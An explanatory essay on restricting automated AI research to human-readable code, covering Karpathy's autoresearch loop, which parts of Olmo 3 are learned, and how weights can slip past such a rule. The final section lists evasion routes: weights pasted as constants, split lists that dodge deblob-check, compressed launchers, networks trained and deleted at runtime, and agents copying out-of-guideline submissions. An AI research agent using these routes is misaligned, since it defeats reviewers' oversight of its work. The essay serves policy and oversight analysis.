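# Restricting automated AI research to human-readable code

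## What it means to limit automated AI research to code

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI. A system proposes a change to the way a model learns, runs the experiment, and decides from the result whether to keep the change. Such systems now write training code, optimizers and learning rules that people used to write. One proposal for keeping their work understandable, called the code-only rule here, is to accept only programs that people can read and to refuse results that are themselves neural networks. Understanding what this rule would restrict requires knowing which parts of a model are written rather than learned.

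### Where the code ends and the weights begin

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as φ_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. Change θ and the same formula behaves differently. A computer first draws θ at random. Training then compares the network's outputs with data, adds the errors up into a single number, the loss L, and keeps shifting the weights in the direction that lowers it. In idealized form,

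dθ/dt = −∇L,

where the gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Real training moves in discrete steps, and the optimizer is the part of the code that turns gradients into steps.

Training uses code, data and computing power to produce a model's weights. A person or an AI writes the code as text, and it specifies the model's architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the training schedule. No one writes the weights, and a programmer who opens the file finds millions or billions of numbers, with no comments or variable names to explain what any of them is for.

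An automated research system usually works on the code. It is typically an agent, which Halverson defines as a language model that repeatedly thinks, calls a tool and observes the result. Here the tools are a text editor and a training run.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a small public example, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. It is a code repository with three files that matter. Nobody edits prepare.py, which downloads the data, builds the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads) and contains the evaluation. The agent edits train.py, about 630 lines of Python that hold the whole model, the optimizer and the training loop. A person writes program.md, the agent's instructions in plain English.

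In each round of the loop, the agent edits train.py, trains a model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor, and checks one score, validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent commits the edit to the version history. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the repository as a test problem and explicitly prohibits its own agents from changing the evaluation function, the time budget, the data or the tokenizer, and from installing new software packages.

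In program.md, Karpathy also tells the agent to prefer simpler code when all else is equal. A small gain does not justify ugly complexity, and deleting something without worsening the score counts as a success. Nothing in the loop enforces this. The evaluation script computes the score but doesn't measure simplicity, which depends on how the agent interprets a paragraph of English.

*The human might be asleep*, by nasuy, describes a session of about ten and a half hours in which the agent ran 126 experiments and kept 23, and the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a longer run that produced 700 experiments and 20 improvements in two days. When Karpathy applied the same 20 changes to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Most of the known changes are modest. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces the log of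 a session with 15 kept edits, including a halved batch size, one extra layer and a handful of new learning rates and starting values.

Critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good architectures and settings. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that a language model "writing arbitrary code" and learning from earlier experiments is far more powerful. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) points out that the older methods mostly searched fixed spaces of parameters or architectures. That paper's own agents edit entire Python training pipelines, including data loading and the low-level routines that run on the processor. The arbitrary code is the important part for legibility, because a person who wrote the list of options knows in advance what any result can mean, but when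 an agent can write any program, somebody has to read what it wrote.

### Stating the rule

Suppose the agent's best idea for a better optimizer is a small neural network. Karpathy's train.py comes with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, whose update formulas a reader can follow in the code. The agent might replace them with a network, trained over many earlier runs, that takes gradients as input and outputs weight changes. The edit to train.py would add only two lines, one to load the network from a file and one to call it. A reader could understand both lines, but the update rule itself would be stored in the file as numbers. Automated search has already produced a learning rule of this kind. DiscoRL, a rule for learning from reward, is itself a neural network.

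Autoresearch mostly excludes such a result by its layout. With only train.py open to change, a trained network has nowhere to go, unless the agent pastes the numbers into the program text. A laboratory with thousands of files needs to say it outright, for instance like this:

> Everything that an automated research system hands over for use must be source code that a competent programmer can read. The system may not hand over weights, or a program that depends on weights it has trained.

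"Artifact" here means anything the system delivers for use, whether a program, a dataset, a prompt or a file of weights. Datasets and prompts don't fit the rule's wording well because they are neither programs nor weights, so anyone who adopts the rule will have to decide how to treat them.

The rule covers the training code, but not the agent that does the research or the model that comes out of training, both of which are neural networks. In Karpathy's autoresearch, the code is 630 lines long, the agent is a commercial coding model such as Claude or Codex, and the trained model has about 50 million weights in the default setup. A developer could therefore follow the rule fully and still produce a model that nobody understands. A far more ambitious proposal would write the AI system itself as plain code.

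### Readable, reviewable, explained

Even within those 630 lines, "understandable" can mean several things, and a rule that secures one of them may not secure the others.

- Code is readable if a competent programmer can say what each line does.
- It is reviewable if someone can check it, as carefully as its use demands, in the time available before it goes into use.
- It is explained if someone can say why it works and predict when it will fail.

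Karpathy's logs contain an example of readable code without an explanation. One of the agent's improvements was to set the random seed to 137. The seed is the number from which the computer generates its random draws, including the initial weights. The change is easy to read and check, but there is no reason why 137 should beat 136, and Karpathy later noted that it had not helped on another attempt. A 5% warmup, meaning a gradual rise in the learning rate over the first twentieth of training, did not reproduce either. That change is harder to dismiss from reading the code, because warmup is a standard technique and a reviewer would probably have approved it.

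Halving the batch size fared better. In nasuy's account it was the largest single gain of the session, 0.0119 bits per byte. In the other log, the agent gave more steps as the reason for a change of the same size, since smaller batches let the optimizer take more steps in the fixed five minutes. This is a full explanation because it makes predictions. The advantage should shrink, or even reverse, in a training run of several days. On slower machines, where few steps fit into five minutes, giving up still more in exchange for steps should help. The second prediction is consistent with nasuy's report that, in a version for Apple computers, a model with a depth setting of 4 beat one with a depth of 8 under the same time limit.

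Whether people can review code depends on how much of it there is and who is waiting for the review. A person can read twenty-three edits to a 630-line file in a morning. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the same kind of loop on Liquid, a template engine that had been in production for twenty years. About 120 experiments produced 93 commits, which together cut parsing and rendering time by 53%. The commits were all in ordinary Ruby, which any Ruby programmer can read. Each had to pass 974 unit tests, a check against the language specification and a speed benchmark. According to nasuy, the proposed change was still open on 19 March 2026, and comments on it mentioned test failures.

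Whether people need to review a change or understand why it works depends on what they are worried about. If the worry is that an agent might slip a hidden function into the training code, a reviewer only has to confirm that an edit to the batch size changes nothing else. An explanation of why the new batch size helps is needed when someone is about to spend months of computing on a recipe that worked in a five-minute run.

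### The case for the rule, and the doubts

The case for limiting automated research to code is that people can inspect and edit a program more easily than a file of weights. They can review a program one change at a time, and Karpathy says he confines the agent to a single file partly because this keeps "diffs reviewable" (a diff lists the lines that differ between two versions). They can also choose which changes to keep. The 20 improvements carried over to a larger model as 20 separate changes, so Karpathy could have left out any he distrusted. A network that served as the optimizer would also have carried over, perhaps very well, but only as a whole.

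Anyone can test a neural network by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs, so code's advantage in testing is smaller than it looks. Code does help testers choose which inputs to try. A branch shows that the program treats two cases differently, and a tester can write a test for each. People can also debate specific changes to a program. After Karpathy posted the log of an overnight session, one reader noticed that the agent had improved its results by applying weight decay, a steady pull of the weights toward zero, to all the weights, although the usual advice exempts some of them. Readers would have had much less to discuss if the session had produced only an opaque file with a better score.

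Against this stand three doubts, and each is serious enough to sink the rule if it turns out to be right.

The restriction may reduce performance too much. Some of the best learning rules may have no compact written form, in which case a program that replaced the network would perform worse. A laboratory that kept to the restriction would then be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't. Researchers can only find the size of the loss by measuring it, and a loss that is small on the tasks used to find an algorithm might be large on others.

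Another worry is that agents will produce more edits than people can read. Autoresearch uses one agent on one file. Kahn reports that Karpathy acknowledged that the training code of frontier models is orders of magnitude bigger, and predicted that every frontier laboratory would set swarms of agents to work on it, with people contributing "optionally" at the edges. Researchers have begun to try teams of agents. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), several agents proposed patches to a version of train.py and were slower at the start than a single agent. If a thousand agents each kept edits at the rate of Karpathy's 126-experiment session, they would leave 23,000 edits every morning, which would take nearly 400 hours to read at one minute each.

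Readable code can also become unreadable after a thousand rounds of machine editing, even if every edit was clear and improved the score. Each edit may add another special case or unexplained constant that makes the file slightly worse. Karpathy's README opens with a joke about this, written from a future in which agents maintain the 10,205th generation of the code base, by then a "self-modifying binary that has grown beyond human comprehension". The repository's main safeguard against that future is a paragraph in program.md where the agent is asked to keep things simple.

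### Why the question is pressing

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research institute at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, with participants from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings. The companies were already using their best models, often before release, to build better ones. One employee described generating around a thousand training environments with internal AI tools, far more than he could have made alone.

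Workshop participants discussed the dangers that people may lose the ability to understand and control the research, and that they may have less time to react to what it produces. Toner and colleagues write that researchers could in principle oversee the contributions of AI systems closely, but they expect "fewer human-legible outputs with less time for human review", because automation speeds the work up and competition discourages delay. The code-only rule would make outputs legible, or at least readable, but it would not create time for review. If anything, it would increase the time needed, since reading is slow.

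Toner and colleagues report that each new generation of models can take on tasks that previously needed a person, so companies can delegate more work to AI. Most workshop participants expected companies to use AI increasingly in their research. OpenAI has announced that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Workshop participants could not settle how far the automation of AI research will go. Toner and colleagues describe several possible courses. In one, AI takes over some research activities, but the rest remain a bottleneck and keep people closely involved. In another, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Under a code-only rule, people would still be available to read the code in both cases. In a third, each improvement speeds up the next, and human involvement in the research and understanding of it fall toward zero. Legible results would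 matter most in this third case, but a laboratory would also have the fewest people left to read them.

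## Which parts of AI development can be written as reviewable code

A code-only rule changes nothing for the parts of AI development that are already programs, but it forbids the trained networks that developers rely on for other parts. Sorting the parts into these two groups requires a model whose developer published all of them, and few developers do that. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, is one that does. Olmicro, one of its newest releases, is a family of five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), the release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training data and code, and the evaluation results. Ai2 also published the training logs and some shorter architecture experiments.

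The Olmicro models are base models, which continue a text but have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training uses rewards and judges. The larger Olmo 3, from 2025, has had this training and is the better example.

### The parts of Olmo 3

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 and 32 billion weights in *Olmo 3*. They published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training logs, and the datasets for every stage. They also published two training code bases and tools for processing and deduplicating data, evaluating the models, and finding test questions that had leaked into the training data.

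The data code in this list uses learned components other than the models themselves. It loads a classifier from a file, or sends each document to another company's language model. A reader has to open the code to see this, because the list shows only code, data and weights. The table sorts what each item contains.

| Part of development | Code | Learned component | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layer definitions | None | Layer sizes, attention window |
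| Loss and optimizer | Formulas, learning-rate schedule | None | Learning rates, clipping bounds |
| Low-level kernels | Attention and output-layer routines | None | None |
| Tokenizer | Splitting routine | None | List of tokens |
| Web data | Blocklist, text filters, deduplication | Language, topic and quality classifiers | Mixing ratios, the text itself |
| Scientific PDFs | Limits on spam words, tables and digits | Text-recognition model, personal-data filter | The text itself |
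| Synthetic data | Syntax checks, test runs | Language models that write the text | Prompts, the resulting text |
| Rewards | Answer checkers, unit tests, constraint checks | Language model as judge | Judge prompts, reference answers |
| Training environments | Service that runs submitted programs | None | Problem statements |
| Evaluation | Answer extraction and scoring | Judge for open-ended chat | Benchmark questions, staff impressions |

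The learned components cluster in data and rewards. The machinery that does the training is code throughout.

### Architecture, loss and kernels

An architecture is a written design. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, and the final layer always attends to the whole input. In Olmicro, four-fifths of the layers are recurrent, which means they carry forward a running summary instead of attending to every earlier token. A programmer can read both designs. An automated search might use a trained network to propose architectures, but its output would still be a design that fits in a source file, so the rule would not forbid any work on architectures.

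The loss is a formula too. During pretraining it is the negative log-probability that the model gives to each next token, added up over the text. Reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and a reward says how good each one is, needs a more elaborate formula, and Ettinger and colleagues list seven changes that they made to a published one. For example, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage

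A_i = r_i − mean(r),

where r_i is its reward and the mean runs over all answers to that question. The published method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division because it inflates the advantages on questions where nearly every answer gets the same reward, which are the questions that are much too easy or much too hard. That change is explained as well as readable. Learned replacements for such update rules exist in research, DiscoRL among them, and the rule would forbid them.

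Kernels, the low-level routines that run on the graphics processor, are code that few people read. Olmo 3 uses custom kernels for attention and for the output layer, plus a compiler that turns the Python model into faster machine-level routines. Nobody reviews the compiler's output, and nobody needs to if they trust the compiler and can read its input. Small differences at this level do affect the learning algorithm. Olmo 3 uses different software for generating answers and for training, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, so the training loss includes a correction factor. A code-only rule would allow kernels written by an agent, as long as someone can read them.

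### Optimizers in use

Most developers still train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, calls AdamW the reference for most current training and gives its formulas. At step t, with gradient g_t, Adam updates two running averages for each weight:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

It then corrects both for having started at zero (the corrected versions carry a hat) and moves the weight:

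θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε).

m smooths the gradient over recent steps, and v tracks its typical size so that a weight with large gradients doesn't take much larger steps than a weight with small ones. The learning rate η sets the overall step length, and ε prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks each weight slightly at every step. Muon, the main newer alternative, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and rescales the smoothed gradient so that no single direction dominates the step.

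*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the optimizers used to train prominent language models, including the 28 that scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score. Every disclosed optimizer is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, and the Muon variants still use AdamW for some of the weights. A rule against learned optimizers would therefore not require these developers to change their optimizers at present. Seven entries are marked "Not disclosed", so the evidence only covers developers who publish their methods. One of the others could be using a learned optimizer in secret, though this seems unlikely.

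New optimizers have trouble displacing AdamW even when they are plain formulas. Ranganath notes that reported gains may shrink once researchers tune both optimizers equally well or test at a larger scale. A learned optimizer would face the same test, which is a reason to expect that requiring optimizers to be readable code will sacrifice little performance for a while.

People can read a formula and still be surprised by how it behaves. The few lines that define the Adam optimizer have been public since Kingma and Ba published them in 2014. Dereich and colleagues studied Adam on a very simple problem, where the data take one of two values and the optimizer has to find the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. Plain gradient descent finds that point, but they proved that Adam reliably converges to it only if the two values are equally common. Otherwise Adam can settle in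 the wrong place, although larger batches reduce the error.

The code also contains numbers that nobody derived. In most of the disclosed settings, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.95. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model has twice the peak learning rate of the 7-billion-weight model, which Ettinger and colleagues call unintuitive, though the larger batches partly compensate. For the later stages of training, they tried several learning rates and kept what worked. A code-only rule has to allow such numbers, since no training program runs without them. It also needs some limit on how many a program may contain, because otherwise a neural network's weights could be written into the program as code.

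### Tokenizers

Developers usually build a tokenizer's list of units by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pair into a new unit, until the list has perhaps 100,000 entries. The routine is short and readable. It builds the list by counting, without gradients, and anyone can look up an entry. Olmo 3 reuses the previous Olmo generation's tokenizer, which was derived from one of OpenAI's.

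Forbidding the list would be odd, and removing it would not make development more legible. Ai2 has also built byte-level models, which have no such list. Ai2's *Bolmo Mix* contains the 172.7 billion tokens of data for them, including a small set to teach them about individual characters. Developers of a byte-level model have one less file to publish for review, but the model has to learn whatever grouping of characters it needs inside its own weights.

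### Filters for training data

Olmo 3's web data began as 252.6 billion documents. Filters, mostly hand-written, cut this to 38.8 billion by removing spam and adult sites, texts that were too short or too long, and texts full of symbols or repetition. Deduplication programs then cut it to 9.7 billion. Together, these steps removed about 96% of the documents, and their only learned component was a small classifier that identifies a document's language.

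Ettinger and colleagues trained a quality classifier to score the remaining documents. It uses fastText, one of the simplest learned text classifiers, which stores a vector for each word, averages the vectors over a document and applies a linear formula to the average. The positive examples came from collections of questions and answers, chatbot conversations, and a forum where people explain things simply. The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles the positive examples, and nobody wrote down what quality means. A second classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics, and the team divided each topic into 20 quality levels, which made 480 groups.

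The scores strongly affect what the model is trained on. One of the team's example sampling schemes drops the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. Only about a third of the deduplicated web documents reached the final training mix.

A code replacement for the classifier would consist of more rules like those that had already run, such as keyword lists, limits on punctuation or scores for sentence length. People can review and argue about such rules, but the rules are bad at telling a clear explanation from fluent advertising, which the classifier was meant to do. To test what learned scores add, Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on GitHub files from the top fifth by a classifier's educational score, favoring the higher-scoring groups. It did better on programming benchmarks than a model trained on an unfiltered sample.

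The team used gzip, the ordinary file compressor, to choose long documents for teaching the model to handle long inputs. Highly repetitive text compresses very well and garbled text compresses badly, so they discarded the most compressible 20% and the least compressible 20%. They also tried using a 4-billion-weight language model, Google's Gemma 3, to find documents where distant context helped to predict a word, but none of the variants they tried beat gzip. This suggests that a developer should try a simple program before assuming that a neural network is better. It doesn't show that classifiers are unnecessary elsewhere, because the comparison covered a single task on documents that had already passed several other filters.

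Other learned filters would be much harder to replace. To remove documents with personal data, the team used Gemma 3 to determine whether each PDF contained sensitive information and what type of document it was. A bank statement and a conference paper may both give a person's name and employer, but only the bank statement needs to be removed. A pattern-matching program finds names and identity numbers easily but would struggle with that distinction. The last step again applied written rules for which combinations of answers to reject, so a reviewer can check the rules but not the model's judgments. The filter removed 4.9% of the documents.

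The PDFs went through a neural network even earlier, when a model called olmOCR extracted their text from page images. This text supplies 13.6% of the pretraining tokens. The team used a conventional PDF text extractor as a fallback and discarded any document that needed it for more than one page in 250.

### Learning which data to use

A classifier at least imitates examples that somebody chose. DataRater, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does without them. A scoring network with weights φ gives every document an importance. A small language model then trains on the weighted data and ends up with weights θ(φ), which depend on the scores. The aim is to minimize

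L_held-out(θ(φ))

over φ, where L_held-out is the loss on separate text. The method computes how a small change in φ would have altered the training steps and hence the final loss, and adjusts the scoring network accordingly. The finished network then rates documents for larger training runs. A reader can follow the procedure, but no person supplied a standard that explains why a given document scored high, and a code-only rule would clearly forbid the network.

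The mixture of topics in Olmo 3's training data is something like readable code. To choose it, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with 30 million weights, each on a different mixture. They fitted a formula that predicts benchmark results from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best prediction. Such a search may use hundreds of small networks, but it produces only one proportion for each topic. The resulting mixture contained much more science, mathematics and software text. In a test with a model of one billion weights, it lowered the average number of bits needed per byte of correct answers by 0.056. Thirteen of 54 tasks got worse, none by more than 0.035.

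A person can read 24 proportions, question them and change one. However, a proportion treats all documents on a topic alike, while DataRater can distinguish two pages from the same website. A developer could measure how much that finer control helps by running both methods on the same pool of documents.

### Text written by models

Language models now write much of the training data as well. Olmo 3's midtraining, a shorter stage that follows pretraining, used about 100 billion tokens, about 58 billion of them labeled synthetic in the data table. One set consists of mathematical web pages that a Qwen model rewrote. After a short test run on this set, the model's score rose by 18.5 points on a set of competition problems and by 27.4 on school-level word problems. Both gains are relative to the model before the run, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on mathematics of any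 kind.

Model-written text isn't always better than natural text. The team kept only one of five synthetic subsets of a public dataset, because the other four did worse than natural web text.

Programs can generate some training text without a language model. In one long-document exercise, the model being trained must say how often certain words occur in a passage. Ordinary code selects the words, and code could also count them and fill in a question template. Ettinger and colleagues had a language model write the questions, which gives more varied wording. But no template could rewrite a web page as a worked solution, so a ban on synthetic data would remove most of what this stage taught.

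### Reward models and preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer. For qualities that are hard to define, such as helpfulness, developers have long trained a network to supply it. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x such that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices that people made. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If the score has a flaw, such as a liking for long answers, the language model tends to find it, and there is no line of code where a reviewer could have spotted it beforehand.

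Preference training can work without a separate reward model. Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. This method still requires a way to decide which answer is better. For their earlier models, a language model judged the answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, they generated one answer with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights and another with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion, and always preferred the larger model's answer.

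That labeling rule fits on one line, and it worked. The larger Olmo 3 model's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a programming benchmark, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6. Simply imitating the larger Qwen model's answers had made Olmo 3 worse. The rule still depends on two networks to write the answers. The team also got further gains from pairs labeled by a judge for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning.

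### Programs and models as judges

Programs computed most of the rewards during reinforcement learning. A mathematics checker normalizes the model's answer and compares it with the reference using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. For programming problems, a cloud service runs the model's program against test cases. For precise instructions, a function checks each requirement, such as a word limit, and gives a reward only if all of them are met. These three kinds of prompt make up about 83,500 of the 104,869 prompts in the reasoning models' data, or four-fifths.

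The remaining fifth is general chat, where a Qwen model with 32 billion weights acts as the judge, reading each answer and returning a score between 0 and 1. It sometimes gets a reference answer to compare with. Anyone can read the judge's written prompt, but its behavior also depends on its weights, which aren't human-readable. Chat makes up 29% of the prompts in the data for the version without long reasoning, so that version depends more heavily on the judge.

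A model can satisfy a programmatic reward without doing the task well. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. The score on one instruction-following benchmark rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on a chat benchmark fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Training used both kinds of reward throughout, so we can't tell from this run which kind caused either change. Still, the largest gain was in a skill that programs can check exactly, and chat quality did not improve with it.

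Tests are also only as reliable as whoever wrote them. For several of the programming datasets, a language model rewrote the problem, wrote a solution and wrote the test cases. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. The result is readable code, which would satisfy a code-only rule. But if the model misunderstood the problem, a wrong solution can pass wrong tests, and a reviewer would have to work through the problem to notice.

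### Environments, evaluation and prompts

A training environment is the setting in which a model acts and gets feedback. The cloud service that runs Olmo 3's programs is a simple example. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (1 December 2026) describes a research agent with 4 billion weights that learned entirely in simulated search environments, which are more elaborate. A framework called DR-Anything generates them automatically. A code-only rule allows an environment that consists of code and stored documents, but not one where a language model plays the user or the search engine, unless the rule makes an exception. Scripted users would comply, but they tend to be much more predictable than real ones.

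Evaluation is mostly code, and developers have more reason to want that here than in any other part of development, because every other decision depends on the scores. Olmo 3's main benchmarks extract an answer with a text pattern or run a program, then count the correct results. A model judges the open-ended chat benchmark. When Ettinger and colleagues applied that benchmark to a competing model, the scoring software could not parse the judge's replies, and they had to leave the entry blank. Scores can also be noisy without a model judge, and the one that varied most between repeated runs came from a multiple-choice science test that a program marks. Before choosing a final checkpoint, the team also tried each candidate on a set of questions and judged it by their impressions, which no rule about artifacts can cover.

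Agent scaffolding is missing from the table because Olmo 3 is a model, not an agent. A scaffold is the program around a language model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. It is ordinary code that contains prompts like Karpathy's program.md. A competent reader understands every sentence of a prompt but cannot say what each one does, because the effect depends on the model and may change with the next version. Developers can also train the behavior into the model, as Ai2 did with DR Tulu 2, so that a written search procedure becomes part of the weights. A strict rule would push developers toward longer scaffolds and prompts instead.

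### How far the rule should reach

A narrow rule would cover the parts that are already code: the architecture, loss, optimizer, kernels, scaffolding and the programs that run environments and benchmarks. Developers like Ai2 would not have to change anything today. The rule would mainly prevent automated research from later replacing readable formulas with networks that score better, and it would be easier to adopt before developers depend on those networks.

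The narrow rule does not cover the parts that determine what a model learns. A research system that is not allowed to deliver a learned optimizer could look for improvements through a learned data filter instead, and a bias in the filter would be at least as hard to find as one in the optimizer.

A broad rule would also forbid learned parts already in use. Olmo 3 would lose its quality classifier, the text extracted from PDFs and the judge for a fifth of its reasoning prompts. If the rule extended to synthetic text, it would also lose more than half of its midtraining data. Some of these parts have workable replacements, as the gzip filter and the preference rule show. For other tasks, such as recognizing a bank statement, no workable replacement is foreseeable. Losses this large would tempt a laboratory to drop the rule.

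The rule's wording also matters most for data. A reward model has to be present while the language model trains, so an automated research system cannot use a new one without delivering it. A data filter runs before training, so the system could train a classifier, use it to select documents, delete it and deliver only those documents. A rule that covers only deliverables would miss the classifier, because the deliverables would include a dataset but no weights. To close this gap, the rule has to require the system to deliver the data with the program that selected it, and that program has to reproduce the selection.

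A ban on weights that the research system has trained itself would not consistently exclude the most opaque components. It would block a new fastText classifier, whose linear formula a person could, with patience, inspect word by word, but allow calls to somebody else's judge model with 32 billion weights. One compromise is to require code wherever it is already the norm and have people maintain a fixed list of existing filters and judges. The research system could use the components on the list but not retrain them, replace them or add others. This would prevent opacity from increasing without requiring anyone to give up a component that works. However, the list will become outdated, and each request to update it will be supported by a measured gain.

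## Defining what counts as code

A rule that requires source code and forbids weights doesn't fully separate the two, because a program may contain as many numbers as its author likes. For example, an agent that has trained a small network to act as the optimizer can print the weights, paste them into train.py as a list, and add a dozen lines of multiplication and addition. The edited file is valid Python, loads nothing from outside, and computes exactly what the network computed.

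### Weights typed in as constants

How conspicuous the list would be depends on the size of the network. Ten characters are enough for a number with its comma and space, and a line of code has room for about eighty. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, give the sizes of two learned components: OPEN, an optimizer with about 1,000 weights, and LPG, a network with about 200,000 that replaces the formula for updating an agent's behavior. Typed in, they would take up

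1,000 × 10 / 80 = 125 lines

200,000 × 10 / 80 = 25,000 lines.

Nobody would overlook the larger network's 25,000 lines of numbers in autoresearch's single editable file, which is currently 630 lines long. The smaller network would lengthen that file by a fifth, and a hurried reviewer might mistake it for a table of settings. Rounding each weight to two digits would roughly halve the smaller network's list, though the network might then stop working. An automatic check that only looks for attached weight files would pass both networks.

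Operating-system developers have faced this problem before. Since about 1996, the Linux kernel has carried firmware, the programs that run on the chips inside devices, as numbers "disguised as source code", according to a statement from the Linux-libre project in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2023). Linux-libre publishes a version of the kernel without these numbers, and its developers have spent years working out how to find them.

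### Other ways around the wording

A program can also read its weights from a separate file. Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* runs GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about 3,000 bytes of C. A patient programmer can work through all of the code, starting with 700 bytes of matrix arithmetic, but the text it generates depends on the weights in the other file.

Linux took the same route. Oliva (2020) explains in *Obfuscated Code* that its developers largely stopped typing firmware into arrays and had drivers load it from separate files. They later moved these files out of the kernel's source tree. The source became cleaner, but most drivers still needed the same unreadable programs. Oliva, who maintains Linux-libre, writes that the move "did nothing to solve the actual software freedom problem". A code-only rule that covered only the source text would encourage people to move unreadable programs into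 separate files in the same way.

A program can use a language model even without network access. A reply to vaibhav2614 in *Can I use LLMs to solve this challenge?* explains that one programming contest ran submissions offline but let contestants include an open-source language model with their code.

Compressed code is another gap, and a badly chosen limit can encourage it, as OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest did in 2026. Participants had ten minutes to train the best language model they could, and the code and weights together could take up at most 16 million bytes. According to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, the total was the raw bytes of the training script plus the bytes of the compressed model, so every line of readable code used up part of the limit. One submission, *New SOTA* (2026), had a training script of 104,721 bytes, which would have brought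 the total to 16,071,321. It instead used a launcher of 26,420 bytes that unpacks the script and runs it, which kept the total 6,980 bytes under the limit. EthanYangTW (2026) shrank a script from 63,396 bytes to 20,555 in the same way. Both submissions were open about the compression, and *New SOTA* came with a readable copy that did not count toward the limit. But nobody can read the program that runs, and a reviewer who reads the copy must also check that the two match.

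Such tricks spread quickly when agents do the work. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that some submissions outside the guidelines scored unusually well, and that other participants' agents sometimes copied them.

Code that contains no weights can also create them. A program could train a small optimizer network from random initial weights in its first few minutes, use it for the rest of the run, and discard it at the end. Every line of the code would be readable and there would be no weights file to find, but no person would have written the update rule that trained the model.

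The last gap is formulas with many fitted constants. Symbolic distillation, which fits a formula to the behavior of a trained network, tends to produce them, and Goldie and colleagues note that the constants "can obfuscate behaviour". One of their formulas contains the factor 0.00030 / sin(cos(relu(−0.06))). The function relu turns every negative number into zero, so the −0.06 has no effect and the whole expression equals about 0.00036. A reader can work this out for one factor, but a formula with forty interacting constants is hardly easier to understand than a small network with three inputs and eight hidden units, which has about forty weights.

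### Limits on constants

The most direct way to keep pasted weights out of code is to limit its constants. Linux-libre has enforced such a limit for years with a script, *deblob-check* (Oliva, 2013), which by default flags any run of 32 or more numbers in a source file. The script also flags requests to load outside firmware. It would find OPEN's 1,000 weights if they were in a single list.

An agent could avoid the check by splitting the list. The script's tests require it to keep two adjacent short lists separate, since ordinary code has many short lists, so forty lists of 25 numbers would pass. The limit therefore has to apply to the total in a component. It also has to count digits as well as numbers, because a single 3,000-digit whole number can hold 1,000 three-digit weights. Limiting the total number of bits meets both requirements. At the usual 32 bits per weight, OPEN contains 32,000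 bits, while the three constants in Adam's formula contain 96.

Limiting the size of the whole program would be simpler, but it separates code from networks poorly. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) allowed decompression programs of up to 1,024 kilobytes, and LPG's 800 kilobytes of weights would fit within that limit. OPEN's weights take up only 4,000 bytes, so a cap low enough to exclude them would also exclude ordinary training scripts, such as the readable script behind *New SOTA*, which is 26 times the size of OPEN's weights.

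The main drawback of a limit on constants is that it flags harmless tables. Much of deblob-check consists of exceptions for number lists that people have inspected and accepted, including keyboard codes, a penguin logo and a table of processor speeds in the documentation. The list of exceptions keeps growing, and a release announcement on LWN mentions a screen font, stored as an array of numbers, that the script had wrongly flagged. Some cases are still a matter of opinion. In *Potential nonfree code in Linux-libre*, Oliva describes 64 bytes in a camera driver that may well be machine code. He left them in because they were few enough that a more readable version might never have existed, and he asked others for their views.

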